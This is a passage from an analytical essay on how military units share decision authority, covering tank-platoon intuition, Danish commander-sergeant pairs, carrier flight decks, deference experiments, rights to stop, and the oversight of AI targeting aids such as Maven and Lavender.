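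Klein's evidence comes mainly from interviews after the event, and people may forget an option they briefly considered and dropped. His group also found that less experienced people, including students learning to lead tank platoons, compared options more often, presumably because they recognised fewer situations. In a joint article in 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist much more sceptical of intuition, agreed that it should be trusted only when the surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the person has had long practice with good feedback. A firefighter sees fairly soon whether the water is working, but a soldier who fires at a figure in a window may never find out who it was. An enemy who dresses as a civilian deliberately makes the surroundings harder to learn.

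*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a misidentification. In August 2009 Ray Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers had been in a firefight for about twenty hours in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the platoon and getting closer. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. One Ranger was shot, and another nearly lost his eyesight to a ricochet. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

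This is one officer's recollection, written seventeen years later in an essay arguing that machines may inform lethal decisions but should not make them. Still, it describes a harder problem than the kitchen fire, because everything Ramos heard fitted what he expected. The snipers and gunners may have known about the intercepts and been looking for an approaching enemy. If so, their reports were no more independent than those in the *Vincennes* control room. Asking where every friendly soldier was might have helped more than asking for another report of enemy movement.

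### The sergeant beside the commander

Recognition depends on experience, and the platoon sergeant usually has more of it than the lieutenant. The sergeant may know immediately whether a gathering crowd is a funeral or the start of a riot, when a new lieutenant cannot tell.

Researchers have written little about how such pairs work. *Connecting the Army Organization* (Andresen, 2025) examines the equivalent relationship higher up. Since 2018 the Danish Army has paired commanders with a senior sergeant, from the company to the head of the army. Andresen interviewed more than fifty people, most of them Danish officers and sergeants, and spent four weeks with a Danish battalion in Latvia.

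The senior sergeant in these pairs stands outside the chain of command and has no formal authority to give orders. He gets some authority from the commander, who publicly treats him as a representative. One battalion commander had told his officers to correct any mistake the sergeant pointed out when visiting them in the field. The sergeant must also earn the soldiers' trust, mainly by telling the commander the truth about their views and conditions. One sergeant said that if he simply ran behind the commander, people would see him as "just a bag carrier".

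It is not always clear whether such a sergeant is advising or ordering. The sergeants usually present what they say as guidance to avoid interfering with the chain of command. One very senior sergeant admitted that the sergeants below him would probably take his guidance as an order anyway.

The commander keeps the right to decide and the formal responsibility. One commander said that he and his sergeant had the same task, but "I alone carry the responsibility". In practice, the two often work out together what a problem is, and sometimes what to do about it, before the commander gives an order in his own name. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the sergeant then has some of the real authority, although the order doesn't show it. Anyone investigating why a commander believed something should probably interview the sergeant as well.

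Commanders also valued sergeants as a source of bad news. One said that whenever he visited a unit and asked how things were going, people told him "really well", even though he knew there were problems. Another described a company commander who thinks all is well while his soldiers are annoyed by the pressure and find it hard to tell him. The battalion learned of such problems through the sergeants, who tend to stay in one regiment for years and know one another.

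The study has serious limits as evidence about combat. Andresen lost his field notes when his computer locked up, so he relied mainly on what people said about their own work. The battalion was in Latvia to deter an attack and had no fighting to do, and the interviews covered the company level and above, not platoons. Andresen openly discusses being a former sergeant. He also contrasts Denmark's relatively informal military culture with the British Army that Charles Kirke described in 2009, where a regimental sergeant major kept his distance from the other sergeants and sent soldiers who came to him with a problem back to the chain of command.

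His interviewees also agreed that leadership was more inclusive outside the combat units. Officers in technical units need their specialists' advice, but all Danish army officers train first as infantry officers, so in the infantry the officer counts as the expert. If that is right, officers feel the least need to ask for advice in the units that most often decide whether to shoot.

### Flat organisation on a flight deck

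Officers on American aircraft carriers cannot easily think of themselves as the experts, because about half of them leave each year and they learn the details of their jobs from long-serving petty officers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) asked how ships with such high turnover and very young crews could launch and land aircraft so safely. They followed two carriers under a total of four captains, and one researcher also watched the first sea trials of a third ship.

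They had expected a constant series of formal orders and salutes. They often found this, but the crew conducted flight operations as if the organisation were relatively "flat". Officers from different units planned the next day's flying by arguing with one another, in person and by telephone, and appealed to a superior only in the rare cases when they could not agree. On the deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately if he saw a danger. Superiors might later criticise his judgement, but they would not penalise him for being wrong and often congratulated him publicly if he was right.

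The crew also checked one another continuously. A landing aircraft catches a cable connected to a machine that has to be set for the aircraft's weight and speed. Separate teams set four of these machines by hand for every landing, and as many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening to the settings for anything unusual. The 250,000th landing on the USS *Enterprise* took place in April 1987. By then the teams had made about a million individual settings, with no recorded setting error that caused the loss of an aircraft.

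Rank still mattered. Rochlin and colleagues call it the lubricant that made the informal work possible, since officers could argue freely when everyone knew who would settle the argument. One staff officer described the crew's different ways of organising itself as "overlays" on the formal hierarchy, with the task determining which applied at any given time.

People often cite the carrier research for a stronger claim, that decisions pass to whoever knows the problem best when the tempo rises. The 1987 article stops just short of this claim. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini developed the idea in 1991, describing crews that moved from a bureaucratic pattern in quiet periods to one based on skill when operations sped up.

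There are good reasons for caution in applying this research to a rifle platoon. The researchers chose organisations because they were already succeeding, so they could not tell whether unsuccessful ones worked in the same way. Flight operations are also only one part of what a carrier does. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book in the field, notes that the original research examined subunits that did not necessarily represent the whole organisation. When the *Enterprise* ran onto a rock off San Diego, Rochlin and colleagues thought that a difficult exercise combining the elements of two exercises might have contributed.

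Flat organisation also seems to need a lot of rehearsal. After one carrier lost just two weeks of preparation to save money, the researchers saw higher risks to the crew and equipment. Platoons in war receive replacements who have not prepared together in this way.

Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 US naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. The Navy introduced angled flight decks and much better landing aids over those six decades, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the way crews shared decisions.

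Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise the whole school of research that grew out of the carrier study. One of their main arguments is that reliability and safety are different, because every person and machine can perform as intended and the combination can still cause an accident. The distinction matters in shooting, because a machine-gun team that always hits what its officer points out is highly reliable, and its reliability makes things worse if he points at his own side.

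### Authority that comes with a qualification

A sailor needs no special certificate to stop work on the flight deck, but only people who have passed a particular course can make some other decisions, whatever their rank. One example is the joint terminal attack controller, who guides aircraft attacking close to friendly troops and gives the pilot final clearance to release weapons. Many controllers are sergeants. A colonel without the qualification may have the authority to approve the attack, but he would normally need the controller to clear the aircraft.

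The ground commander and the controller are responsible for different parts of one decision. The ground commander decides whether to attack the target and accepts the risk to his own troops. The controller decides whether each aircraft may release its weapons on its current approach, and can abort the attack if something looks wrong. Unlike a colonel, a controller can lose his authority by falling out of practice, because he must practise regularly to keep his qualification.

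Armies normally require a qualification to guide aircraft dropping bombs near their own soldiers, which prevents an enthusiastic but untrained officer from doing it. They rarely come closer to giving experts position authority for what they know. In an emergency, someone without the qualification may have to guide the aircraft, and the aircrew must then do more of the checking.

However, someone whose certificate shows that they have met a general standard can still make a fatal mistake about one detail. On 9 June 2014 an American B-1 bomber killed six of the soldiers it was supporting in Zabul province, Afghanistan, five of them American and one Afghan. The soldiers had infrared strobe lights to mark them as friendly. Investigators found that the bomber's targeting equipment could not detect such lights, and that the people conducting the attack had failed to take this into account.

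The controller can also be just as wrong as the commander about who is on the ground. At Kunduz, the air controller gave the pilots the false report of troops in contact. Such controllers depend on the commander they serve for much of what they know, and perhaps for their next assignment.

### When the junior person is right

A group may not listen to a junior person even when she has been given authority. Torrance (1954), in *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decisions in B-26 Crews*, studied American bomber crews made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. The best-known task in later accounts of the research is a puzzle about a man who buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. Each crew member worked out alone how much money the man made, and then the crew agreed on a single answer.

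The correct answer is $20, which anyone can check with simple arithmetic. Textbooks usually report that crews adopted it about 94 per cent of the time when the pilot had it beforehand, 80 per cent when the navigator did and 63 per cent when the gunner did. More than a third of the gunners who were right therefore failed to persuade their two colleagues, even though they could prove their answer. Rank may not have been the only reason, since gunners had probably had less schooling than the officers and may have explained themselves less confidently.

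Torrance's puzzle involved no danger, but many researchers believed stress would strengthen the hierarchy, with juniors deferring more and leaders listening less. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested this on 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student saw his supposed partner on a screen, which in fact played a recording. Some saw a Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and others a Seaman Webster, whom they outranked.

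The students looked at 25 slides, each showing two chequered patterns, and said which contained more white. For each slide, a student made a first choice, saw Webster's choice and then made a final one. The researchers had picked patterns that people found impossible to tell apart, and made Webster disagree most of the time. To create stress, they told some students that tear gas would enter the room during the task and that only their own final score would count for the team. They never released any gas.

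| Student's rank compared with Webster's | Gave way to Webster, no stress | Gave way to Webster, under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 43.0% of disagreements | 58.9% |
| Higher | 26.7% | 40.5% |

Students deferred more to a lieutenant than to a seaman, and stress made them defer more to either (p < 0.001 for both effects). This matched the prediction about juniors but contradicted the one about leaders, who became more willing to accept a subordinate's judgement under stress. The gap between the ranks stayed almost the same, at 16 percentage points without stress and 18 with it.

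Driskell and Salas suggest that people under stress want to test their opinions against those of others, or to share the responsibility if things go wrong. They regard the leaders' greater openness to advice as generally good. It would be less welcome if a leader accepted advice mainly to spread the blame. A leader who is open to everyone also still has to judge whom to believe, and the leaders in Hollenbeck's experiments spread their trust too evenly.

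A more important limit of the experiment is that the higher-ranking students always saw Webster's answer, whereas a real seaman has to say that he disagrees. If he has already deferred in his own mind, his superior has no disagreement to consider. *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* (Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues, 1998) suggests that he may well defer. Inexperienced pilots in that study expected a captain to be more skilled than another crew member described in identical terms.

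The slides also had no right answer, so the students lost nothing by deferring. In a cockpit, deferring to the captain can lead to a crash. In a 1971 study that Driskell and Salas cite, captains in a simulator pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach to landing, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take control. In January 1982, an Air Florida jet took off from Washington with snow and ice on its wings. The co-pilot hinted several times during the take-off that something was wrong, but the captain did not react, and the jet hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River.

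### Challenge, the right to stop and refusal

Airlines and armed forces responded to such accidents by making challenge part of the job. US Army aircrews, for example, learn a "two-challenge rule". If a crew member fails to respond to two challenges in a row, another takes over his duties. The rule makes speaking up easier because a junior who is following a procedure need not worry so much about seeming insolent.

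Assertiveness training for juniors probably works only if their seniors are trained too. Driskell and Salas cite research in which low-status members of a group received such training. They participated somewhat more, but the high-status members became quite hostile because they thought the others were behaving inappropriately. Training for whole crews has a better record. In a 2001 review of such programmes, Eduardo Salas and other researchers found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour. The researchers could not establish whether it prevented accidents.

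Challenging a commander's decision also leaves that decision with the commander. The F-15 crews at Kunduz questioned Colonel Klein's account of the threat, but he still got the air strike he wanted.

A right to stop is stronger because the person who uses it does not have to persuade anyone. Whether it suits a particular decision depends on what an unnecessary stop would cost. Suppose a soldier or sailor thinks there is a probability p that an action is about to go badly wrong. Stopping it is worthwhile if

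pH > (1 − p)C,

where H is the harm that stopping would prevent and C is the cost of stopping for no reason. A needless halt on a flight deck usually costs a few minutes. If a crash would be 100 times worse than that, a sailor should stop the deck even when he is only 1 per cent sure of the danger. In a firefight, holding fire may get someone killed. If the harm from shooting the wrong person is only twice the cost of holding fire needlessly, the soldier should stop only if he is more than one-third sure.

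These numbers are invented, but they suggest where armies could adopt the carrier's rule. Most attacks that a commander plans in advance are more like flight deck operations than a firefight. At Uruzgan, a pause to establish whether there were children in the vehicles would probably have done little harm, but the screeners had no right to demand one.

Even a formal right to stop does little if people expect to suffer for using it wrongly. The carrier crews' superiors seem to have understood this. A sergeant who gets a bad report for mistakenly halting an attack will not halt another, and neither will anyone who hears about it.

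Soldiers must also refuse some orders. German law forbids a soldier to obey an order if doing so would be a crime. Under US military law, soldiers may generally presume that an order is lawful. Obeying an unlawful order is a defence unless the soldier knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. On 16 March 1968, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw US soldiers murdering villagers at My Lai, Vietnam. He landed between the soldiers and a group of civilians, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked the people he was trying to rescue, and confronted a lieutenant who outranked him.

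Refusal is essential in a case like My Lai, but it does little to prevent honest mistakes. Nobody who believed the reports on Ramos's ridge had reason to think the order to fire was criminal. A soldier who merely doubts the facts may face a court martial if he disobeys and turns out to be wrong. A right to ask for another look would serve him better.

### How much discretion junior leaders have

Under mission command, junior leaders are supposed to choose their own methods, but they give differing accounts of how far they can. In the best-known complaint, *Stifled Innovation?* (2002), Leonard Wong, a researcher at the US Army War College, reported that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Higher headquarters also told them how to carry out much of it. Wong argued that captains who made so few decisions of their own would not learn to innovate.

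That was before the invasion of Iraq. In a 2004 study, Wong described lieutenants and captains there who had to improvise because their units were scattered and nobody had trained them for much of the work, such as dealing with town councils. The same army that closely restricted its junior officers at home left them largely to themselves in the war, so they first had to exercise judgement where mistakes did the most harm.

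In 2015 Wong and Stephen Gerras also found that officers who could not meet all their requirements routinely reported that they had. So officers did have some discretion, but they used it to choose which rules to neglect, and hid the choice from their superiors. A RAND Corporation report, *Reducing the Time Burdens of Army Company Leaders* (2019), suggests that the overload persisted, even though the Army had begun to cut mandatory training.

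The results of the Army's own leadership survey are more positive. In the 2010s, a clear majority of the officers and sergeants who responded said they were satisfied with their freedom at work, although junior sergeants tended to be less satisfied than senior officers. Most of the people the Army invited did not reply. The questions also covered a leader's duties in general, so someone could be satisfied with her freedom to run a motor pool without ever having tried to question a target.

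These surveys therefore do not establish how often a lieutenant or sergeant feels able to hold fire, ask for another look or stop an attack that a superior wants. An army could ask them, but Andresen's commander, who always heard that things were going really well, would have reason to doubt their answers if the questions came from the chain of command.

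## Using machine recommendations in a targeting decision

A lieutenant who doubts a sergeant's report can ask him what he saw, and the sergeant can explain, hesitate or change his mind. Decision-support software now makes recommendations on many of the same matters, but it holds no post, and an officer usually cannot ask it how it reached its answer. Officers may still defer to it if they believe it is more accurate than they are.

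### Where the software enters

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026) lists the targeting tasks that tools on the Maven Smart System support, from combining intelligence to assessing the damage after a strike. Companies other than Palantir supply some of the models behind these tools. The table below shows whose work the software takes over or assists at each stage of the targeting process.

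| Step | What the software does | Whose expertise it replaces or supplements | What a person still has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks objects in images or signals that may be military | Imagery screeners | What the software has missed |
| Identification | Classifies an object, or links a person to an armed group | Intelligence analysts | Whether the underlying records are right and current |
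| Ranking | Puts possible targets in order of priority | Targeting staff | Whether the priorities still serve the commander's purpose |
| Matching | Proposes a weapon or a sensor for each target | Weapons specialists and operations staff | Whether another unit needs it more |
| Harm estimate | Estimates the damage to people and buildings nearby | Collateral damage analysts | Whether the target itself is what the file says it is |
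| Approval | Presents the file to the holder of target engagement authority | Nobody, officially | Whether the attack is lawful and wise |

Some of these outputs are much easier to check than others. If the software marks a tank in a photograph, an analyst can look at the photograph. If it links a man to an armed group because of his telephone contacts, the analyst may have to repeat hours of intelligence work to check the link. The software saves the most time on this second kind of task, so checking its output properly would lose most of the time saved.

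POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a hypothetical example from Britain's planned digital targeting web. A radar detects a suspected tank, and the system tells a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system selects the best nearby weapon. The drone usefully provides a second source before anyone fires. POST describes the web as support for human operators, but the example does not specify who orders the weapon to fire. In another example, about drones attacking an island base, people at a headquarters confirm the threat and give the order.

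The software also reduces the number of people who see a target file. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Each person in the larger cell had some chance of noticing that a building was a school, and the software has to make up for their absence. British planners have adopted the principle "automation by default, human by exception", according to RUSI's research on European targeting.

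### A score in place of an adviser

Under French and Raven's definition, expert power depends on what the follower believes, so software can have it as easily as a person can. If a commander accepts every recommendation, the software's output also determines what happens, much as the advice of an adviser with real authority does. Unlike software, however, an adviser can be asked for his source and can lose his job for inventing one.

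A software recommendation often comes with a confidence score. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a hypothetical case in which a commander receives a recommendation from an ally's system at 0247, with a score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and his legal officer has thirty seconds to advise him. Neither has met the analysts who spent sixteen hours watching the target.

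A score of 0.94 may mean a 94 per cent chance that the target is genuine, if engineers have checked the scores against known cases similar to this one. Otherwise it may show only how closely the image resembles the examples used to train the software, though a commander might still read it as a probability. Even an accurate program can produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 100 of them are military. If the software flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles and 1 per cent of the civilian ones, it flags 95 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones. Fewer than half of its alarms are right, but a commander who knew only that the program was "95 per cent accurate" would expect far more of them to be.

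Someone also has to set the threshold score above which the software reports a target. A lower threshold reports more genuine targets but also more civilians. Setting it means deciding how much risk civilians should bear, but an engineer or a staff officer may do this months before the commander sees a target file.

The order in which software presents targets can also influence a decision. War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on defence, describes a "triage trap", in which automated sorting determines which options a commander ever sees. Staff officers have always had this power, as at the briefings that Major Smith described, but a commander can at least ask them what they left out. Peter Layton, an Australian defence researcher whom The Cove cites, adds that software tends to favour easy targets over hard ones, and to favour what it can count, which would include tanks but not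 the goodwill of a village.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The US military has used AI more heavily against Iran than in any earlier conflict, according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (CNN, May 2026). Several sources familiar with the operations told CNN that AI tools, including Anthropic's language model Claude, had searched data and flagged possible targets for commanders. General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said that the command had built a system able to attack more than 1,000 targets a day, and that his successor was using it against Iran.

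Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated part of the process in a video that Palantir published in March. Staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Maven let them put a detection straight into a queue for commanders to consider. The main drawback of removing this mostly clerical work is that a person who retypes coordinates sometimes notices that they are wrong.

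Observers disagree about how much the software decided. War on the Rocks argues that AI differs from earlier military technology because it "reaches the verdict itself", faster than anyone can question it. RUSI's commentators reply to such claims that Maven hosts many tools with different degrees of automation, that people work between them, and that the system does not take in raw data and produce an approved target. Both descriptions could be true of different steps. A program may effectively decide which of 5,000 objects deserve attention while a person still decides about each attack.

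Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that "humans make decisions", and a Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with its operator and the chain of command. These statements establish who has position authority, but not how long each person looked at a file, what else that person could consult or how often anyone rejected a recommendation. The US has not published that information. RUSI's commentators also consider the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear, and nobody has yet established whether AI contributed to the strike on the school at Minab.

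### The arithmetic of approval

At the reported rate of 900 strikes in the first twelve hours, a single approver would have had 48 seconds for each. Ten approvers dividing the work equally would have had eight minutes per strike, and a hundred would have had 80 minutes. War on the Rocks similarly calculates about 86 seconds per strike from another widely reported figure, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours.

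The sum is only an illustration, because commanders probably made most of the decisions before those twelve hours. RUSI's targeting researchers say that an attack on this scale was possible only because the US and Israel had combined decades of data. Staff could have reviewed a fixed target such as an air base weeks earlier, and a commander could have approved a whole group of targets together. The word "strike" is also ambiguous. If four bombs hit four corners of one airfield, a spokesman might count four strikes even though the commander made one decision.

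A team preparing 900 targets in advance would have had far more time. If ten reviewers worked eight hours a day for 20 days, they could spend about an hour and three-quarters on each.

Advance preparation creates a different problem. A file can be correct when a reviewer approves it and wrong when the missile arrives, so someone has to check it again shortly before the attack. At ten minutes each, checking 900 targets would take 150 hours, which would require 13 people working the whole twelve hours without a break. A headquarters with hundreds of staff could manage this, though Central Command had only one civilian-harm specialist left when the war began. If nobody did such a check, it was probably not because it was impossible.

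People have less time to review each target as a war continues. According to RUSI, the US carried out hundreds of strikes a day for another five weeks. A force gradually runs out of targets it prepared in peacetime, so more of the later ones will have been mobile or newly discovered, and the people approving them had less earlier work to rely on.

### Lavender in Gaza

The longest public dispute about approval time concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a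 man. They also said the army did this although it knew that the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender existed but denied most of this account. It called Lavender "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said its systems were designed to help human analysts, not replace them. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The Cove reports that the army called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact".

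Kahn and colleagues side partly with the army. They write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Their source is a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. If so, the commanders bear more responsibility for the results, because they chose how much doubt to tolerate.

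If the magazine's figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked in error, and the army probably had time for longer checks. A hundred analysts could have spent 20 minutes on every name in about 15 eight-hour days. A hundred qualified analysts would be hard to find during a war, and many names never led to an attack. Still, a 20-second check would have been a choice about staff and priorities more than a limit imposed by the war.

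The two accounts agree that a person approved each attack. They disagree about whether that person examined anything except the machine's answer. If the analysts did an independent check, Lavender was a large index that saved them time. If they checked only the target's sex, Lavender had most of the real authority over who was a militant. The army's records of how many names its analysts rejected, and why, would help to settle the matter, but it has not published them. The Cove's article draws a reasonable conclusion, that an army using such a system needs a written procedure which an outsider can check. (It also lists "Gospel" and "Habsora" as two further systems, although Habsora is simply the Hebrew name for Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack.)

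### Experiments on following the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a program's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of a partly hidden aircraft whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some rounds included no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

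Participants with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often, after 25 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The figure was about 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

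The result is weaker evidence of bias than the title suggests, because people who do little better than chance at a task have good reason to change their answers when given advice. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, when guessing would have given them 2.5.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

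| Result in the easier rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The difference in following wrong advice is statistically significant (p < 0.001 for the unadjusted figures). Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested, whereas the description made little difference to the civilians. The cadets were enthusiastic about the uses of AI but, unlike the civilians, tended to disagree that AI was more accurate than people.

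The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, and they count 516. But with 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be only about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The 516 therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, many of the "rejections" came from cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a first answer could explain why people did not switch.

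West Point's training may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice, as the researchers suggest, but the experiment did not test this. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 per cent right in practice compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but five practice rounds measure ability only roughly. The cadets also took part three years after the civilians, when many more people had used AI, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

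A more important limit for targeting is that every participant answered before seeing the AI's answer. An officer who opens a queue of recommended targets sees the machine's answer first. He has no earlier judgement to defend, so he may be more likely to accept the machine's answer. The experiment also could not measure what people fail to notice when a system raises no alarm.

Other recent research on soldiers has mostly asked for their opinions. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, including a 2025 experiment in which members of the US military judged hypothetical AI systems with different features. They conclude from this work that soldiers may trust AI in principle but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Such studies can help predict whether officers will welcome a system, but they cannot show how a tired officer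 responds to the two-hundredth recommendation of a shift.

Reliable software may make that officer less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who reviews 50 targets a day will see five mistakes a day if the software has an error rate of 10 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, he will see one about every three weeks, and by then he may have stopped looking for them. The more accurate software is still preferable because it produces far fewer errors overall, but its effect on the officer is a reason to design the checking carefully.

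The opposite error, rejecting correct machine output, can also kill. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the USS *Vincennes* as a case of this error, known as algorithm aversion. The record supports the claim that the ship's combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but not the paper's broader claim that the system correctly identified the aircraft and the crew rejected its answer. The paper also uses air defence as a case study, and recommends combining training, design and procedures to reduce automation bias.

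### Which level of command gains

Software of this kind gives a headquarters a reason to keep more decisions. In Dessein's model, a superior should delegate because her subordinate knows something she does not. If Maven gives a general almost the same picture as the battalion commander has, the general has less reason to delegate. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an essay in The Defence Horizon Journal, warns that a seemingly complete picture may tempt senior officers to direct every small action. It quotes the French Army's observation that centralising digital tools can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative".

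The same technology can also strengthen small units. A company has no imagery analyst, but a program on a drone or tablet can do part of an analyst's work and may keep working when the enemy jams the link to headquarters. The technology also helps small units use the longer range of their weapons. The number of targets is another reason decisions move to lower levels of command.

Greater reach does not give a small unit a wider view of the campaign. The RUSI researchers cite some evidence from Ukraine that units used scarce surveillance to hunt drone crews when attacks on supply depots would have mattered more. Each attack may have made sense to the unit that carried it out, but a headquarters would have been better placed to see what the force was giving up.

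The essay in The Defence Horizon Journal argues that commanders should move back and forth between central and local control as an operation develops. They might centralise the opening of a campaign, for example, and delegate more as the fighting becomes confused. The argument is sensible but conceptual, with no field evidence, and the essay's three-dimensional model of command does not specify when a brigade commander should switch.

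Nobody seems to have measured whether these systems have moved decisions up or down the chain of command. They may do both at once. Suppose a national headquarters sets the priorities and thresholds in a program, and a captain 500 kilometres away decides whether to approve the targets it recommends. An organisation chart would show a highly decentralised force. But if the captain approves nearly everything, the people who chose the settings control most of the outcome. Their decision should therefore have a named person responsible for it and a written record, as other delegations of authority do.

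### Procedures for checking a recommendation

The Cove's article offers five procedures that a unit could adopt while Australian doctrine catches up. Its author, who writes "as someone who has been in the room", presents them as examples to start a discussion. No trial of the procedures has been published.

| Procedure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Call and response | The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data. The commander acknowledges each aloud | People can recite a score without knowing what it means |
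| Bias flag | Staff mark a recommendation if its training data are of unknown origin, an ally supplied it, or someone recently updated the model | The flag changes the paperwork and the later review but does not delay the strike |
| Second pair of eyes | A second officer must approve strikes above a set level of risk | The second officer may rely on the same screen |
| Legal officer's script | The lawyer asks five set questions, which the commander acknowledges | In a thirty-second window, each question gets six seconds |
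| Review after the strike | The unit records the model, the score and the checks, and a higher formation studies the records together | It helps only with later strikes |

The best single item is the first question in the lawyer's script, which asks whether the target is distinguishable as a lawful one on evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". A commander who cannot answer yes knows he is relying entirely on the machine. The last question asks what the lawyer would want to know with ten more seconds, which invites the lawyer to voice a doubt he might otherwise keep to himself. The call and response would also have helped at Uruzgan, where the commander never learned how confident the screeners were.

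A second officer will catch many more of the first officer's errors if he uses different evidence. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that each officer would catch half of the errors on his own. The first officer lets 25 through. If the second officer's mistakes are independent, about 12 or 13 remain. If he looks at the same screen and makes the same mistakes, all 25 remain, now approved by both officers. To make shared mistakes less likely, the force could give the second officer another sensor's images or hide the first officer's decision from him.

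Hiding the machine's answer at first could also help. An analyst would write down what he thinks a building is before the software shows its classification, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. This takes time, so a force might do it for only one file in ten, or for every target near civilians. The written judgments would also provide a record of how often the analysts and the software disagree.

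Auditing overrides means recording each time a person rejects a recommendation and later checking whether the rejection was correct. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret by itself, because the software may be excellent or the officers may be approving everything. An auditor would therefore also have to investigate a random sample of accepted recommendations. Airport security managers insert false images of weapons into the X-ray display to find out whether screeners notice them. An army could do the same with false targets in exercises, though it would be reckless to put them in a live queue.

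An audit works only if investigators can reconstruct what happened. A War on the Rocks article contrasts opaque software with the 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul, in which investigators could establish what the analysts had seen and assumed. The article also suggests using AI as a permanent red team that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. That could work well for questions a tired officer forgets to ask. But if the red-team program uses the same outdated database as the program it checks, it will probably repeat the same errors.

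The Cove's article also proposes a new legal review whenever somebody retrains or replaces a model. Engineers can change software overnight in ways that would take years with a missile, and tests of the old version are only limited evidence of how the new one will perform. Reviewing every small correction would be impractical, so a force would need to define which changes are large enough to require a review.

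### Speed and time

Military practitioners have a serious argument for speed. A slow check can also get people killed, because a missile launcher may leave ten minutes after someone finds it and then fire on a city. Kurilla argues that AI gives commanders an advantage by turning hundreds of thousands of data points into something coherent. Some practitioners also told RUSI's targeting researchers that enemies do not feel bound by legal and ethical rules, and that it is therefore too dangerous for safeguards to slow down Britain and its allies.

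The argument about the launcher is much better than the argument about the enemy's conduct because it depends on a particular threat, which a commander can weigh against the danger to civilians. An enemy's violations do not release a force from its own duties under the Geneva Conventions, as the essay in The Defence Horizon Journal points out.

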